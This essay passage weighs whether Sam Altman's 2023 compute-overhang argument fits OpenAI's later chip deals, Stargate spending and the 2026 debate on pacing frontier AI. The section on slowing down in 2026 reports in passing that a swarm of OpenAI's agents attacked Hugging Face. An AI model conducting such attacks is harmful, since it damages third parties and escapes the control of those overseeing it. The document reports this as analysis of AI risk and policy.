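Altman did not logically contradict himself. His 2023 claim about short timelines can be true even if he later adds to the overhang for other reasons. The two would conflict only if he had also said that keeping the overhang small mattered more than those other reasons, and he never wrote that.

Building more chips is in practical tension with the argument, because in both worked cases the build-out makes takeoff faster than in the same world without it. A defender can avoid this by showing that the build-out would use up a later surge or that the growth was coming anyway. The size of the effect is much less clear. Davidson's model suggests that it is modest before AGI, and Whitfill and Wu's two models give different answers about how much compute matters afterwards.

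The evidence that Altman was insincere is weak. He was raising money for a chip company within nine months of publishing the overhang argument, which left little time for him to change his mind, but that company was far smaller than the later plan. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought he might have used arguments that seemed to fit without thinking hard about them or using them to guide later decisions. That would be careless rather than dishonest, and the chip plan is consistent with both explanations. Private remarks about overhang from early 2023 would be better evidence of what he believed.

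## What Altman and OpenAI said and did about compute afterwards

Altman returned to Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, about five weeks after the Journal's report, and Fridman asked him about the $7 trillion. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he replied that he had never said OpenAI was raising that sum. Fridman reminded him of his post joking that it might as well be $8 trillion. "I meme once there's misinformation out in the world," Altman said.

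Altman still argued for a large build-out of compute. "I think compute is going to be the currency of the future," he said, and he wanted the world to be "investing heavily to make a lot more compute". He thought compute was like energy, which people use more of whenever it gets cheaper. Demand for phone chips was more limited, in his view, because most people need only one phone, so a company that made ten times as many chips would not sell ten times as many.

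A few minutes later Fridman asked Altman whether he felt the pressure of an arms race. Altman said that in some ways he did, and returned to the four combinations of timelines and takeoff speeds from 2023. He still thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were "the safest quadrant", and added, "But I do want to make sure we get that slow takeoff." He did not mention overhang in either answer, and Fridman did not ask how the two answers fitted together. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the chip plan the month before, listed both remarks in his notes on the interview without connecting them.

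Altman's silence about overhang is only weak evidence that he had dropped the idea, since he had also left it out of his 2023 interview with Fridman. Earlier in the 2024 conversation, he described another way to keep progress gradual, by releasing models in small steps so that people had time to adapt. That may spare the public some surprises, but it would not slow a lab whose unreleased systems were improving quickly.

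### Orders, plans and spending

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX to build data centres in the United States. That autumn OpenAI made deals with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The industry measures such deals by the electrical power the chips will draw, in gigawatts.

| Date | What OpenAI announced or others reported | Size | Status |
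|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate data centres | $500 billion over four years | Plan |
| September 2025 | Nvidia systems | At least 10 GW | Letter of intent |
| October 2025 | AMD chips | 6 GW | Signed agreement |
| October 2025 | Chips designed by OpenAI with Broadcom | 10 GW | Term sheet |
| October 2025 | Altman's total for all commitments | About 30 GW and $1.4 trillion | Commitments over several years |
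| February 2026 | Compute spending up to 2030, reported by CNBC | About $600 billion | Target given to investors |
| End of 2026 | Compute at OpenAI's disposal | Above 5 GW | Dylan Patel's forecast |

The rows overlap, because the data centres will house the chips, so their sizes can't be added together.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave the forecast in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, recorded in 2026. He said OpenAI had started the year with 2 gigawatts of compute. He put the price at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, apparently for a year's use. At that price, 2 gigawatts cost $20 billion to $30 billion a year and 5 gigawatts cost $50 billion to $75 billion, so OpenAI has spent only a small part of the $1.4 trillion.

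The $600 billion target is less than half of the $1.4 trillion, but it covers a shorter period. Altman had spread the $1.4 trillion over about eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Spending $600 billion in the five years from 2026 to 2030 would average $120 billion a year. The actual reduction could be smaller than the difference between these averages, because OpenAI expected to spend more in later years.

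A commitment from OpenAI can add to the world's chip supply long before OpenAI pays for anything. Dylan Patel explained that a cloud company usually signs up a customer first, then builds the data centre with money borrowed against the customer's commitment. OpenAI's commitments therefore help finance construction, and even one that it later scaled back could have led someone to build a data centre.

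### Buying chips without building fabs

None of these deals was for a fab. OpenAI designs some of its own chips and buys the rest of its computing. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, described this arrangement in August 2026 in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026). She presented the company's first custom chip, Jalapeño, and named ten partners that supply chips, cloud computing, data centres or energy.

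Buying chips gives OpenAI a larger share of what the industry can make, whereas the 36 new fabs that Altman reportedly described to TSMC would raise the total. Large orders do encourage chipmakers to expand, but slowly. Dylan Patel traced the delay to Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Zeiss is planning to make enough mirrors for about 100 machines a year by 2030, and Patel thought demand justified more.

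Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host (the two are not related), calculated that it takes about $6 billion of fabs to produce a gigawatt of AI chips a year. At that rate, raising world output from 50 to 100 gigawatts a year would require about $300 billion of fabs. Buyers would then have to spend far more on what the fabs made, since servers and networking cost $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. A fairly small investment in fabs could therefore greatly increase the compute available for others to buy.

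The host asked what would happen if someone convinced that AGI was coming took over every company in the supply chain and pushed each to produce as much as possible. Dylan Patel agreed that money on that scale would change things, but only if every supplier expanded, and he did not expect this in the next few years. Altman had proposed something similar in 2024, but he has not carried out the part of his plan that would most worry someone who thinks slow growth in chip supply will restrain takeoff.

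Still, the world is on course to spend more than $7 trillion on AI. Dylan Patel put AI investment at slightly over $1 trillion in 2026 and about $2 trillion in 2027, and the podcast's estimate for the decade is more than $10 trillion. Alexander had expected "normal capitalism" to pay for the build-out eventually, but over decades. The speed of the build-out gives some support to Zoellner's view that the growth was coming anyway. However, OpenAI can hardly call the growth outside its control, because it and its rival Anthropic are taking about a third of the new compute in 2026.

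In 2025, Lovely wrote that his article had "aged quite well", since OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals that year. He was right that Altman would keep pursuing compute on a huge scale. The deals are weaker evidence about takeoff than you might expect from the total, because much of the money was for later years and none of it went directly into fabs. But Lovely never argued that only fabs could create an overhang.

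### What Altman said as the orders grew

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described infrastructure investment as one of the loops that reinforce AI progress. This is close to the critics' view of how chips affect takeoff, but he did not present it as a danger.

The economist Tyler Cowen came closer to the subject of overhang in October. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he asked whether superintelligence might not need much compute, which would make Altman's investment in compute a bet against progress. Altman was sure that people could make "incredibly smart models with much less compute", but said he would bet "every day" that they would want more compute anyway if it was cheap.

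Someone worried about overhang would see Cowen's case as the dangerous one, because it would leave most of the world's chips unused. Altman reasonably took the question to be about whether anyone would buy the chips, and did not say how such a surplus would affect takeoff.

He also told Cowen that AI might help to design the next generation of chips, and that robots might build robots and data centres build data centres. He thought this could make chipmaking much easier. It would also loosen the limit on takeoff that his 2023 argument relied on, which was the slow growth of the chip supply. He said the shortage at the time was of energy.

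In 2026, Friar gave the same commercial reason for more compute, which was that total use rises as AI becomes cheaper because more tasks become worth giving to it. Altman did not answer the charge of contradiction in either interview, and Friar did not discuss takeoff in her post.

### Scarce chips and spare chips

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Steve Newman uses "overhang" to mean the resources that were ready for AI companies when ChatGPT appeared, including chip factories that could switch to AI chips, large amounts of digital text, and office work that people already did on computers. The industry drew on these to increase the world's AI compute a thousandfold from the start of 2022 to the spring of 2026, when it was doubling every seven months.

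Chip factories are running out of non-AI production that they can switch to AI. Newman reports a forecast that AI will use most of the world's memory-chip capacity in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. On the conventional view, AI will use most advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, and compute can then no longer grow at the current rate. This fits the headroom reading of overhang, and it is the best evidence so far for the defence that an early build-out uses up the room for a later surge. New fabs on the scale Altman wanted would have created that room again.

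Developers used the new compute as it arrived. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because of heavy use of its Astra model. OpenAI evidently had no large pool of idle chips.

However, a company can move busy chips from one job to another. Dylan Patel said the leading labs had been using about 50 percent of their compute for research, 10 percent for developing the final models and 40 percent for serving users. A lab that moved all its customer compute to research and development would have two-thirds more compute for that work. If the world's AI compute doubles every seven months, it takes about five months to grow by two-thirds. A lab could make the switch much faster, though it would lose its revenue.

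Dylan Patel believes the labs have begun to make this switch. Anthropic kept adding compute while its revenue growth slowed, so he concludes that more of each new megawatt must be going to research. He called this self-evident, but earlier in the interview he had given another possible explanation, that labs earn less from each megawatt when they hold back their best models. His figures were also about Anthropic, and OpenAI may be dividing its compute differently.

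A second kind of slack is harder to use, because labs find it difficult to coordinate a single run across many sites. According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for the main phase of training its Mythos model, which lasted about two months, at a time when it had around 2 gigawatts. If someone solved the coordination problem, the largest run could grow about tenfold without new chips. Patel's estimates also imply that the world had about 50 gigawatts of AI compute at the start of 2026, or 250 times what Mythos used. In 2023, Davidson saw room to give one training run a bigger share of the world's chips. That room therefore seems to have shrunk, as he expected, but a good deal of it is left.

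OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is also relevant to the defence that specialised chips could not run a very different kind of AI. It is built for inference, which means running trained models, but Friar reported that it worked well on models from two Chinese developers as well as on one of OpenAI's. A company that had just trained an AGI would need this sort of chip to run copies of it, unless the AGI worked very differently from current models.

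### Slowing down in 2026

In October 2025, Altman set a goal of having an AI system that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026. That September, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for the whole industry to slow down on the day of that report.

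Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting, Siddiqui reported on September 11. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call to slow the improvement of AI models. Altman quickly replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI (Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He acknowledged that emphasizing safety more would have downsides, but thought they were worth accepting to keep public confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). Berkowitz's account of the exchange does not mention overhang.

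Two things had persuaded Amodei: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This view supports the premise behind Altman's original argument, that time is worth more once powerful systems exist. It conflicts with what safety researchers told Alexander in 2023, which was that they already had as much work as they could handle.

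In November Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

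Supporting a slowdown is consistent with what Altman wrote in 2023, when he wanted a slow takeoff and thought developers might one day have to limit the compute used for new models. But if chips keep arriving at the old rate, slowing training creates the kind of overhang he warned about. At Newman's doubling time, the stock grows by about 5 percent in two weeks, 22 to 34 percent in 60 to 90 days, and more than threefold in a year. Short delays therefore add little to the overhang. A long delay could be followed by a jump if developers ended it suddenly, but that risk would be lower if they kept a steady limit on the pace of training instead of rushing to catch up.

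Altman also wanted short timelines because he thought they would make coordination easier. The heads of the two leading labs agreed in public within hours, and Dylan Patel expects those labs to take 40 to 50 percent of the world's new compute in 2027, so an agreement between them would cover a large share of it. Agreeing on the details is harder. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will have difficulty getting every leading developer to accept one. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

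Governments could also limit compute itself. Dylan Patel pointed to efforts in New York, Texas and Ohio to restrict data centres or make them more expensive, which he expected to reduce supply. Such restrictions would slow the growth of the overhang, which would continue under a limit on training alone.
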